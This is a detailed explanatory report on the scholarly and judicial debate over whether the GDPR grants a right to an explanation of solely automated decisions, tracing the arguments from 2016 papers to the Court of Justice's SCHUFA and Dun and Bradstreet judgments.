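# The GDPR "right to explanation" debate over opaque automated decisions

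## What does the GDPR say about automated decisions, and how did the dispute begin?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied in every member state since May 2018. It restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Since 2016, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a person who receives such a decision can demand an explanation of it, and whether the explanation would help them.

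The dispute began with a difference between two passages of the GDPR. Article 22(3) gives a person subject to a solely automated decision the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view, and to contest the result. Recital 71, a numbered paragraph in the law's preamble, lists nearly the same protections but adds that the person should receive specific information and have a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The dispute is over this right to an explanation. Recitals, unlike the articles of an EU law, are not binding, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) point out in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that Recital 71 is the only place in the GDPR where such a right explicitly appears.

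### Article 22 and Recital 71

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives "data subjects", the people whom the data are about, the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This report calls a decision that meets both conditions a solely automated decision. How much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated was itself disputed, and that dispute reached the courts. Article 22 expressly includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. Recital 71 gives the examples of an online credit refusal and recruitment software that works without human intervention.

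Article 22(2) lifts the restriction in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller, which is the company or body that decides why and how to use the data. The second is when EU or national law authorises the decision; Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The third is when the data subject has given explicit consent. A lender would normally rely on the contract or consent, while a tax office would normally rely on a statute.

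Who must provide the safeguards depends on the exception. When a decision rests on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller to take "suitable measures" to protect the data subject. These must include "at least" human intervention and a chance for the data subject to express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable measures, but Article 22 does not specify them. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Decisions under any of the exceptions may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

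The safeguards in Recital 71 apply "in any case", so they extend to decisions that a statute authorises. They include two that Article 22(3) lacks, "specific information to the data subject" and an explanation of the decision. The recital would also exclude children from such decisions. But it uses "should" throughout, whereas the article uses "shall".

That difference in verbs reflects the legal status of recitals. A recital sets out the reasons for a law and helps judges choose between possible readings of an article. It cannot create a duty by itself, so a data subject who sued a bank on the basis of Recital 71 alone would lose. The legal scholars Selbst and Powles (2017) add in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that a recital still matters, because it assists interpretation and so helps determine what the binding law is.

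The preamble can help interpret Article 22(3) because "suitable measures" is vague and "at least" leaves the list open. A data subject's lawyer can therefore argue that these measures include an explanation. The controller's lawyer can answer that legislators deliberately put the explanation in the preamble and left it out of the article. The drafting history turned out to matter a good deal to that answer.

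### The duties to inform in Articles 13 to 15

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which appears in three other articles, came to matter at least as much. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) require the controller to tell people that automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind exists and, "at least in those cases", to give them this information, along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. The wording is identical in all three articles and is binding, but it does not include the word "explanation".

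What differs is the moment at which the controller has to act:

- Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly. The information is due at the time of collection, which normally means before there is any decision to explain.
- Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, as when a credit agency buys payment records. The controller has a reasonable period, of one month at most. The information is due sooner if the controller first contacts the person, or first passes the data on, within that time.
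- Article 15 is the right of access, under which people can ask a controller what data it holds on them and how it uses them. Here the data subject makes the first move and may do so after a decision. The controller has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or requests are numerous.

Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible, in plain language and normally free of charge. Under Recital 63, which accompanies the right of access, trade secrets and software copyright can limit what is disclosed, but they should not justify withholding all information.

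Little of this was new when the GDPR was adopted in 2016. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which it replaced, already gave people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions (Article 15) and a right of access to the logic behind them (Article 12(a)). Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judge the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR to be stronger, at least on its face. After two decades of the older provisions, courts and regulators still had very little guidance on what either one meant.

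The 2016 wording was still the law in late 2026. EU governments were working on amendments by then, but the Council of the EU's press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced only their agreed position for the negotiations.

### Why machine learning made the question urgent

A decision can be solely automated without machine learning. Suppose a bank's scorecard adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts five for a missed payment. Software can apply the scorecard without a human, and the bank can explain any refusal by listing the points. A machine-learning system instead derives its rules by finding patterns that predict the outcome in thousands of past cases. These patterns are correlations, so they show that people with certain features tended to repay, but not why.

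Two Oxford researchers, Goodman and Flaxman, started the dispute with their 2016 paper *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They drew on an article by Jenna Burrell that distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithmic systems, and considered each in relation to the GDPR.

One source of opacity is that companies and public bodies deliberately keep their decision procedures secret. Article 13 partly addresses this, though Goodman and Flaxman thought it unclear whether a company would ever have to disclose its algorithm or its training data. Another source is a lack of technical literacy, since most people could not understand the code even if they had it. Article 12 tries to remedy this by requiring intelligible language. The last source is a mismatch between the way these systems optimise, over a very large number of variables at once,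 and the scale on which people reason. Goodman and Flaxman found no article that addresses this mismatch.

The mismatch differs from secrecy and illiteracy because the company itself may understand the decision no better than its customer does. How severe it is depends on the model. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so a person can see how it works, but it can represent only simple relationships. A random forest averages over many decision trees, and no single tree gives the reason for the result. Goodman and Flaxman thought neural networks posed perhaps the biggest challenge. They saw some promise in methods that measure how strongly each input influences a trained system's output without looking inside the system.

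A 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argued that a controller who has to inform people of the criteria behind a decision must first know those criteria, so to that extent the algorithm must not be a black box. Selbst and Powles accept with little regret that if a technology cannot meet a legal requirement, nobody can lawfully use it for that purpose unless the law changes.

### Goodman and Flaxman's claim

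Goodman worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and Flaxman in Oxford's statistics department. They wrote their paper, which is a few pages long, for a workshop on human interpretability at a machine-learning conference in New York in the summer of 2016. They meant to brief engineers on a new European law that was coming and would make work for them. In the abstract of an early version, they wrote that the law "will also create" a right to explanation, by which users could ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They changed this to "effectively create" in a later version, and most people quote the later wording.

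About half of the paper concerns discrimination. Goodman and Flaxman argue that a ban on using sensitive data achieves little if it covers only the sensitive variables, and may be impossible to obey if it covers everything that correlates with them. A later version adds a simulation of lending, using datasets of 500 people in which the majority and minority groups both repay 95% of the time. The algorithm still refuses to lend to the minority when that group makes up less than 30% of the population, because the algorithm is cautious and its estimates are less certain for a group with fewer examples.

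Goodman and Flaxman give much less space to the legal case for a right to explanation, and they changed it between versions. In the first version, dated 28 June 2016, they relied on the recitals in the GDPR's preamble. They wrote that the article on automated decisions did not elaborate on safeguards beyond human intervention, but that "the GDPR recitals" also entitled the data subject to an explanation.

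The first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper quoted the wrong law. The text it printed as the GDPR's article on automated decisions is Article 11, from Chapter II, *Principles*, of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), which has the same date as the GDPR and governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. The recital it quoted was that directive's paragraph 38. The mistake did their argument little harm, because paragraph 38 and the GDPR's Recital 71 use identical words about an explanation. But it does explain why they remarked that the article named no safeguard beyond human intervention. That is true of Article 11 of the police directive, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR names two more safeguards. Goodman and Flaxman later printed the correct article but kept the remark.

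By then Goodman and Flaxman had also changed the legal basis for the right. The revised text derives it from Articles 13 and 14, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". It cites Recital 71 only in the half on discrimination, where Goodman and Flaxman say that recitals are not themselves law. Selbst and Powles presume that this was why they changed the basis, since a text that is not binding cannot impose a requirement. The new basis was sounder, but they argued for it just as briefly. They quote the phrase, remark that it raises the question of what it takes "to explain an algorithm's decision", and go straight on to the technology. They do not address whether information about the *logic involved* amounts to an explanation of a *decision*, which a sceptic would dispute. They also do not discuss the identical words in Article 15, the only one of the three provisions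 that a data subject can invoke after a decision has been made.

They were more specific about what an explanation would have to contain. Someone must be able to describe the trained model in words people can understand, and an explanation must at least show how the model's input features relate to its predictions. It should answer questions such as which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

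Both of those questions are about the model in general, but a rejected applicant would first ask why the model refused *her*. In their abstract, Goodman and Flaxman promise an explanation of a particular decision, but an account of how the system works could meet the standard in the body of their paper. Selbst and Powles also noticed this mismatch, and concluded that Goodman and Flaxman had made no strong claim about the scope of the right.

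The press was less careful about scope. On 5 July 2016, a week after the first version appeared, the news site Fusion reported that EU citizens might get a right to explanation of the decisions algorithms make. On 11 July, *Wired* reported that artificial intelligence was putting the internet on course for a "huge clash" with Europe, and Quartz and *Forbes* covered the subject in the following months. In January 2017, Nick Wallace, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, attacked the right as a harmful restriction on artificial intelligence.

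Official bodies also repeated the claim that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. In a paper arguing that this right does not exist, Wachter and colleagues cite as examples the UK's data protection regulator, a House of Commons committee and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, whose members had voted on the GDPR less than a year earlier.

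## Does the text of the GDPR create a right to explanation?

Wachter and colleagues answered Goodman and Flaxman in 2017, and Selbst and Powles replied to Wachter's paper later that year in the same journal. Selbst and Powles agree with Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR entitles people to some information about how an automated system works, but they disagree about whether this information has to explain the decision a particular person received.

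### Explanation of the system and explanation of the decision

Wachter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. An explanation of the system describes how it works in general, including the data it uses, its criteria and the purpose of its results. An explanation of the decision gives the reasons for one result about one person. They also distinguish explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, they argue, a controller can explain only the system, because the reasons for the decision do not yet exist.

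A hypothetical lender's software starts every applicant at 600 points, adds 2 points per thousand euros of yearly income, and subtracts 40 for each missed payment and 30 for a recent move. Approval requires 650 points. Before anyone applies, the lender can announce that it scores people on income, payment record and recent moves. After it refuses a woman who earns 40,000 euros, has missed one payment and has just moved, it can also tell her that she scored 610 and show her the calculation (600 + 80 − 40 − 30).

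As popularly understood, the "right to explanation" would entitle a person refused by an automated decision to be told afterwards why she was refused. Wachter and colleagues deny that the GDPR grants this right.

Selbst and Powles think the line between explaining a system and explaining a decision is in the wrong place. Wachter and colleagues count feature weights and "case-specific decision rules" as part of an explanation of the decision. But the lender deducts 40 points for a missed payment whoever the applicant is. Selbst and Powles point out that a trained model normally works the same way, applying one set of rules to all cases, with only the input data differing from person to person. They conclude that anyone who can explain the system can also explain the decision. Whether this helps the refused applicant depends on how much of the system the GDPR's articles require the lender to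 disclose.

### Article 22(3) and the rejected draft

Wachter and colleagues examine three possible legal bases for the right, beginning with the safeguards in Article 22(3). Since that article does not mention an explanation and Recital 71 does not bind, they find no right there. They also argue that legislators left it out on purpose, and cite the drafts:

- The European Commission's proposal of 2012 contained no right to explanation.
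- The European Parliament's report of November 2013 put one in a binding article. The safeguards were to include human assessment and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".
- The Council, which represents the governments, kept the explanation out of the article in its draft of December 2014 and suggested putting it in the recital.
- The final text of 2016 followed the Council.

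Selbst and Powles reply that negotiators made and rejected many proposals, so one should be careful about inferring much from any of them. The negotiators started from the 1995 Directive, and their failure to agree on an addition to it is inconclusive. They may also have left the explanation out of Article 22(3) because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information.

This reply does not fully answer the point, because the negotiators moved Parliament's words to the preamble instead of deleting them. That is better evidence of a deliberate choice than an ordinary rejected amendment. But it bears only on Article 22(3), where the two papers are close to agreement. Selbst and Powles accept that Article 22 cannot by itself be the source of the right, and use it to support a right they find in Articles 13 to 15.

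The rejected wording also has an oddity that neither side's argument accounts for. In Parliament's draft, "such assessment" refers back to human assessment, and Selbst and Powles insert the word "human" when they quote it. Read literally, the draft provided for an explanation of what a person decided after reviewing the case, but did not clearly provide for an explanation of the machine's original result.

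Wachter and colleagues also appeal to the rule of law, arguing that because authorities can fine a controller for neglecting its duties, the law must first state those duties explicitly. This is a reason to be cautious about reading new duties into "suitable measures". The argument has less force against Articles 13 to 15, which explicitly require controllers to give "meaningful information" and leave only its extent in doubt.

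### Articles 13 and 14: information before the decision

Goodman and Flaxman's revised paper relied on Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues answer with what they call the "timeline problem": these duties arise when the controller collects the data, before any decision is made, so the information can only describe the system. They add that both articles refer to Article 22(1) and (4) but not to the safeguards in Article 22(3), so the text does not connect the "logic involved" with the right to contest a decision.

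The timing argument does not always hold for Article 14, as Wachter and colleagues partly admit. A lender that buys an applicant's credit record has up to a month to give notice and could refuse the applicant within days, so the notice could come after the decision.

Selbst and Powles reject the argument about Article 13 too. Once a controller has a person's data, it could run the model and explain the result before issuing any decision. They also note that none of the three articles mentions the timing of a decision. Only Recital 71 does, and it accompanies Article 22.

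Their point holds for an online loan form, where the software has all its inputs the moment the applicant submits them, but not for a bank that takes a customer's details when she opens an account and refuses her a loan five years later. By then her income has changed and the bank may have replaced its model, so it could not have explained the refusal when it collected the data.

### Article 15: the right of access

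Because the right of access has no deadline, Wachter and colleagues concede that an explanation of the decision is plausible "at first glance", but they find several signs in the wording that Article 15 covers only an explanation of the system. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and they think it is incoherent if the decision has already been made. The German version refers to *intended* consequences. Article 15 also uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, whereas in Recital 71 the legislators wrote "explanation of the decision".

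Selbst and Powles have a good answer to the argument that Article 15 should be read as narrowly as Articles 13 and 14 because the wording is identical. Wachter and colleagues read Articles 13 and 14 narrowly because of when the duties in them arise. Article 15 does not share that timing, so this reason does not apply to it, and identical wording is not enough to justify the narrow reading.

The meaning of "envisaged consequences" is less clear, and Selbst and Powles offer two readings without choosing between them. The phrase may require the controller to state separately what follows from the result, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate. Or it may qualify the words before it, so that the controller must explain the logic of how the system treats this particular data subject. Neither reading rules out a request made after the decision, since a refused applicant still faces further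 consequences if, for example, other lenders will see her score.

Wachter and colleagues themselves say that the wording alone cannot settle the matter. They therefore turn to the 1995 Directive, which gave people access to "knowledge of the logic involved", and to what member states made of it:

- In France, people could learn the general logic and the types of data, but not the weight of each feature, or at least not fully.
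- In the United Kingdom, controllers had to disclose the factors they considered, without the exact weights.
- Germany gave people a right to know the "logical structure" of the processing and, separately, a right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable decision explained. Wachter and colleagues infer that German legislators did not think "logic involved" covered reasons, or they would not have needed the separate right.
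- In Austria, most rulings required only an account of how the system worked. But in 2007 the country's Data Protection Commission said that the right could extend to the criteria and their weights, so that a person could understand how a decision came about.

They also cite the 2014 SCHUFA judgment, in which Germany's Federal Court held that a credit agency had to reveal the data behind a score but not the weights, the formula or the comparison groups. Wachter and colleagues explain that the judgment is a weak precedent on automated decisions because the court found that a human had made the decision, so it did not rule on how much of the "logic involved" a controller must disclose. The Austrian remark is weak too, because the applicant in that case had not invoked the provision in question.

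Selbst and Powles dismiss the German and Austrian material because it is non-binding, comes from only two member states, and interprets little-used provisions that the GDPR has replaced. They are right about its authority, but they leave out France and the United Kingdom. Across the four countries, national lawyers had mostly taken wording very similar to the GDPR's to mean general information.

### The "right to be informed"

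According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR grants only a limited "right to be informed". People can learn that a controller makes solely automated decisions and how its system works in general, but the controller's interests, such as protecting trade secrets, can limit what it must disclose. The information may be minimal. Wachter and colleagues cite a German commentary according to which a controller satisfies its duty to inform people about a decision's consequences by saying that a low credit rating can affect a customer's payment options.

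Selbst and Powles object to the name and even more to the paper's title, which says that a right to explanation does not exist. But Wachter and colleagues count an explanation of the system as one meaning of "explanation", and they describe their right to be informed as a limited right to such an explanation. Selbst and Powles call the title irresponsible, and they expected the defendant in the first court case on the provision to cite it in its brief.

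They have a point about the title, but they go too far in calling the narrow version of the right a straw man. Wachter and colleagues did not invent that version, since Goodman and Flaxman's abstract and Recital 71 both refer to a particular decision.

### What makes information "meaningful"

Selbst and Powles base their case for a right to explanation mostly on the word "meaningful". The Directive required "knowledge of the logic involved", while the GDPR requires "*meaningful* information about the logic involved". They complain that Wachter and colleagues never analyse the added word.

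Their own analysis starts from the fact that Articles 13 to 15 set out rights of the data subject. The information must therefore be meaningful to *her*, and she is presumably not a technical expert. Selbst and Powles regard this much as certain. They present the rest as argument about how courts and regulators ought to read the text:

- The test should be functional. Information is meaningful if it enables the data subject to do something, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3).
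- There should be a minimum. She must learn enough to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, for example to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination.
- The form should be flexible. A rule that every explanation must list the principal factors could rule out neural networks that someone could usefully explain in another way.

The translations arguably give some support for reading the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" flexibly. The French and Dutch versions use a word meaning "useful", while the German word is closer to "informative".

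An explanation can also have value in itself, because people want some control over their lives. Selbst and Powles accept this but do not base their argument on it, because nobody could say how much explanation a person's autonomy requires. They fear that a concrete interest like trade secrecy would outweigh such a vague one.

Wachter and colleagues had read the change from the Directive the opposite way. They thought the Directive's reference to the logic in any automatic processing of data "concerning him" was more open to interpretation than the GDPR's wording, and they wrote that the GDPR appears to offer less protection than some existing laws. Selbst and Powles call this "an unfathomable reading", but they misreport it slightly. Wachter and colleagues were comparing the GDPR with national laws based on the Directive, and Germany's went further than the Directive required.

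Selbst and Powles have the better argument about the word "meaningful", since legislators who add it presumably want it to make a difference. But the word doesn't settle whether the information must cover the individual decision, and Selbst and Powles expressly make no claim about the full extent of the right. The EU's data protection authorities issued draft guidelines in October 2017 that gave support to both sides. According to passages that Selbst and Powles quote, people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand its basis, yet Article 15 implies general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision".

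*Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017), another reply in the same issue of the journal, describes the problem with these algorithms as a lack of "readability" and "legibility" for the people concerned. On that view, disclosure is not enough if the person cannot understand it. A later article, *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, derives the right from several provisions read together. This is a fair challenge to Wachter and colleagues' method, which examines the three legal bases largely one at a time. Article 15 could provide the information, and Article 22(3) could establish the purpose it has to serve.

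### Does a full explanation of the system explain each decision?

Wachter and colleagues mention "complex probabilistic analytics" as an obstacle to explaining individual decisions. Selbst and Powles reply that this misunderstands the technology. A model may output a probability, and building it may involve chance, but the finished model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output until someone changes the model. A complete explanation of many systems therefore contains everything there is to know about each case. The data subject also has her own data, or can get them under Article 15.

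If the invented lender's applicant has the formula, she can work out her 610 points herself, even before she applies. She can also see that she would have reached 650 with no missed payment, but only 640 by staying at her old address. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision in advance when a model is simple or linear and the controller fully discloses it.

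Now suppose the lender tells her only that it considers income, payment record and recent moves. She might catch an error, for instance if she has not moved at all, but she cannot work out her score or tell whether the lender refused her because of the missed payment or the move. She has an explanation of the system but not of the decision, so the distinction Wachter and colleagues draw does hold when disclosure is partial. Partial disclosure is also the realistic case, since neither paper argues that the GDPR requires a complete explanation, and French and British law had required only roughly this kind of list.

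Selbst and Powles anticipate the example. They write that a bare list of features is "not much of an explanation" and could count as meaningful only if the law's purpose were merely to make people feel that they had some control. They may well be right, but then the applicant is entitled to more than the list because of the functional test, and determinism adds little to the argument. Meeting that test may even require more than the formula. The applicant can see from the formula that a recent move lowers the score by 30 points, but to judge whether this deduction discriminates against an ethnic minority, she would also need to know how often members of different groups move.

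Averages raise a similar difficulty. The lender might report that income has the largest average effect on scores across all its customers. This would mislead a man who earns 100,000 euros, has missed five payments and scores 600, because his income is not the problem. Selbst and Powles discuss such outliers and answer that each data subject holds the right individually, so information that is meaningful to most customers can still be inadequate for him.

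If the lender replaces its formula with a large neural network, the result is still deterministic, but the applicant would learn nothing from a printout of millions of weights, and the lender may understand them no better. The determinism argument does not help here, because it shows only that someone who can explain the system can also explain the decision. The lender could still describe which data the network uses and what the score is for, which is the sort of general account that Wachter and colleagues have in mind. But Selbst and Powles are right to doubt that a decision is always harder to explain than a system. The lender could give a counterfactual explanation by running the network again without the missed payment to see whether the applicant would then pass, and it would not need to understand the rest of the network to do so.

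The remaining case is random output. Suppose the lender approves half the applicants between 600 and 649 points by lot, to find out how many repay. The formula explains why the woman with 610 points was in the draw, but nothing explains why she lost. Selbst and Powles say there is nothing more to explain, and they are correct as far as reasons go. But their claim about timing fails, because nobody could have worked out her result beforehand. In 2017 they considered such systems atypical. Large language models, which usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, have since made random output much more common.

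### Four routes to a right

Wachter and colleagues did not think the question was closed. They described four ways in which a right to an explanation of the decision might still arise:

- **National law.** A member state could create the right itself, as Germany had done under the Directive. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, analyse newer explanation rights in French administrative law.
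- **Voluntary practice.** Controllers could choose to offer explanations as one of the "suitable measures" in Article 22(3).
- **Article 22(3) in court.** Judges could hold that a person needs an explanation in order to contest a decision.
- **Article 15 in court.** Judges could hold that "logic involved" includes the reasons for a particular decision.

They ranked the two court readings as the most plausible. Their argument for the Article 22(3) route, which is close to Selbst and Powles's functional test, is that the right to contest a decision is meaningless to someone who cannot understand how the controller reached it. They add that the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy would support this reading. But they note that the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998 let people demand a new decision without giving them any way to assess the old one, so a right to contest can exist without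 an explanation. Unlike the Article 15 route, this route would also leave out decisions that a statute authorises, because Article 22(3) does not apply to them.

They were less consistent about Article 15. They ranked it among the most plausible routes to a right to explanation, called it "plausible (but unlikely)" a few paragraphs later, and called the same reading "implausible" in their recommendations. Yet the Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in its Dun and Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, and Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" such a right.

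## What have the courts and legislators decided?

### The regulators' guidelines

Until the Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, the main official interpretation was in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve whatever the computer proposes. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result.

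The Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines of October 2017 supported both sides of the dispute over explanations. In *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, Veale and Edwards (2017) thought that the draft only partly clarified the right to explanation and perhaps added confusion. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, but guidelines do not bind courts. Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019) nevertheless argued in *Rethinking Explainable Machines* that regulators' powers to investigate and fine companies mattered more than the scholars' dispute over the GDPR's text.

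### When a credit score counts as the decision

Wachter and colleagues warned in 2017 that Article 22 might cover too few decisions to protect many people. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a controller seemed able to avoid it by adding a minor human step. The European Parliament had proposed to restrict decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but negotiators dropped "or predominantly".

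In the SCHUFA judgment of 2014, a German court treated the credit score only as preparation for a decision made by a person at the lender. On that view, a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes no decision, however closely lenders follow its scores.

The EU Court of Justice took a different view in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

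The Court broke Article 22(1) into three conditions and found that the score could meet all of them:

- There must be a "decision". The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

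The Court held that a credit agency's score is itself a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its main practical reason was the right of access. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have made none and would not owe the applicant any information about the logic involved. The lender might owe her that information but would generally not have it.

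This ruling restores some of what Parliament lost when "or predominantly" was dropped, but it does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that rejects 98% of applicants with a low score plainly draws strongly on it, but one that rejects 60% of them after looking at their payslips and savings may not. The Court also did not explain how much human review is enough when a bank calculates its own scores and an employee signs the refusals. The Working Party's test of whether the reviewer has authority and competence is still useful in those cases.

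The Court said little more about what counts as "similarly significant". It found that a score with such consequences affects a person significantly "at the very least". That was easy to conclude about a loan, but it gives little guidance on less serious decisions.

The Court also settled a dispute, described by Wachter and colleagues, over whether the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions is a right to object or a prohibition. Lawyers had read it both ways. The Court held that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle" and that nobody has to invoke it individually. A lender that automates its refusals therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) from the start. Under a right to object, it could have automated them until a customer complained, and most customers never would.

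SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for its scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court of Justice sent this question back to the Wiesbaden court.

### The Dun and Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice had suspended another case about a credit score, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), until it decided EU SCHUFA, and gave judgment on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun and Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford the 10 euros a month.

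CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the judges held that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score.

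That ruling was final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then sued the city in the Administrative Court of Vienna. By then there was a further reason for suspicion, because the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had rejected her based on the assessment it received.

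The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used in CK's score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also let her check this information by supplying a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, although this would involve other people's data.

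In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how detailed the information must be and whether it must explain why a person received a particular rating. It also asked whether the information must enable that person to contest the decision and check whether the agency was telling the truth. Its other questions concerned trade secrets and third parties' data.

### What the Court requires

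The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the automated mechanism works and "the result of that decision". In its formal answer on this point, the Court said the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

The Court arrived at the phrase "procedure and principles" by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". Some suggest that the information is useful, others that it is important or intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

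The Court's most important argument was that people are given this information about a solely automated decision mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view and contest the result. They cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

The Court then turned to Recital 71, which provides that people "should" have the right to obtain an explanation. The Court wrote that, according to the recital, they "must" have it. It used the recital only to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. In doing so it followed *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), written by the Court's own adviser on the case. This was a new use of the recital. In the EU SCHUFA judgment, fourteen months earlier, the Court had drawn on Recital 71 to list the safeguards that a national law must contain, but had not included the explanation.

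The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency would therefore not meet its duty by disclosing only the formula on the Vienna expert's list. The controller should instead find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind the decision, a standard the Court took from the Working Party's guidelines. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

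The Court also said that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the agency tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this form or rule out others.

The Court gave CK less ability to verify the explanation than the Vienna court had proposed. She can use other parts of the right of access to check her personal data and the credit profile itself. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency showed her, the agency must explain the difference. But the Court did not hold that every explanation must include enough evidence for the recipient to test it. The words "actually applied" forbid an invented explanation, though a person may have no way to detect one that is plausible.

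The Court's answers apply to decisions that fall under Article 22(1), but it did not examine whether this decision did. Nobody had asked it whether losing a phone contract worth 10 euros a month is "similarly significant" to a legal effect.

### Trade secrets

In 2017 both sides of the scholarly dispute expected trade secrecy to limit the right. The German SCHUFA judgment had let the agency withhold its weights and formula, and Austrian law went further by generally excluding access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

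In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, but that this must be weighed against the data subject's interest in each case. The GDPR therefore precludes a national rule that fixes the outcome in advance. A controller that thinks the requested information contains trade secrets or third parties' data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see.

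This makes it harder for a company to refuse all disclosure by citing secrecy, since it must show the material to an official who can order its release. The data subject is still in a weak position while the official decides, because she has to argue for the release of documents she has not read. The Vienna court had asked what rights she should have during this closed examination, and the Court of Justice did not list any.

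### How the judgment compares with the 2017 readings

On most points the Court came closer to Selbst and Powles than to Wachter and colleagues. It found the right in Article 15, where Selbst and Powles had looked for it. Wachter and colleagues had considered that reading possible but unlikely. The Court's argument from purpose is nearly the same as Selbst and Powles's functional test. Wachter and colleagues had made a similar argument under Article 22(3), but because the Court chose Article 15, the right also covers decisions that a statute authorises.

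The Court also used Recital 71 as an interpretive aid, which is the role Selbst and Powles had argued recitals have. It did not discuss the drafting history of Article 22(3), which Wachter and colleagues had relied on. A sceptic could still object that the Court used Article 15 to reach a result that the negotiators had declined to make binding.

The Court treated the "envisaged consequences" in Article 15 as a separate item that the controller must state alongside the logic, which was one of the two readings Selbst and Powles had offered. Wachter and colleagues had instead taken the phrase as a sign that Article 15 concerns only the future.

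Wachter and colleagues were right that the identical wording in Articles 13, 14 and 15 matters, since the Court held that the three provisions form a whole. But the Court did not use this point to narrow Article 15, as they had. It also left unsolved the timeline problem they raised, which is that Article 13 information is due when the data are collected, before any decision has been made. Article 13 can therefore hardly require as much as Article 15 does.

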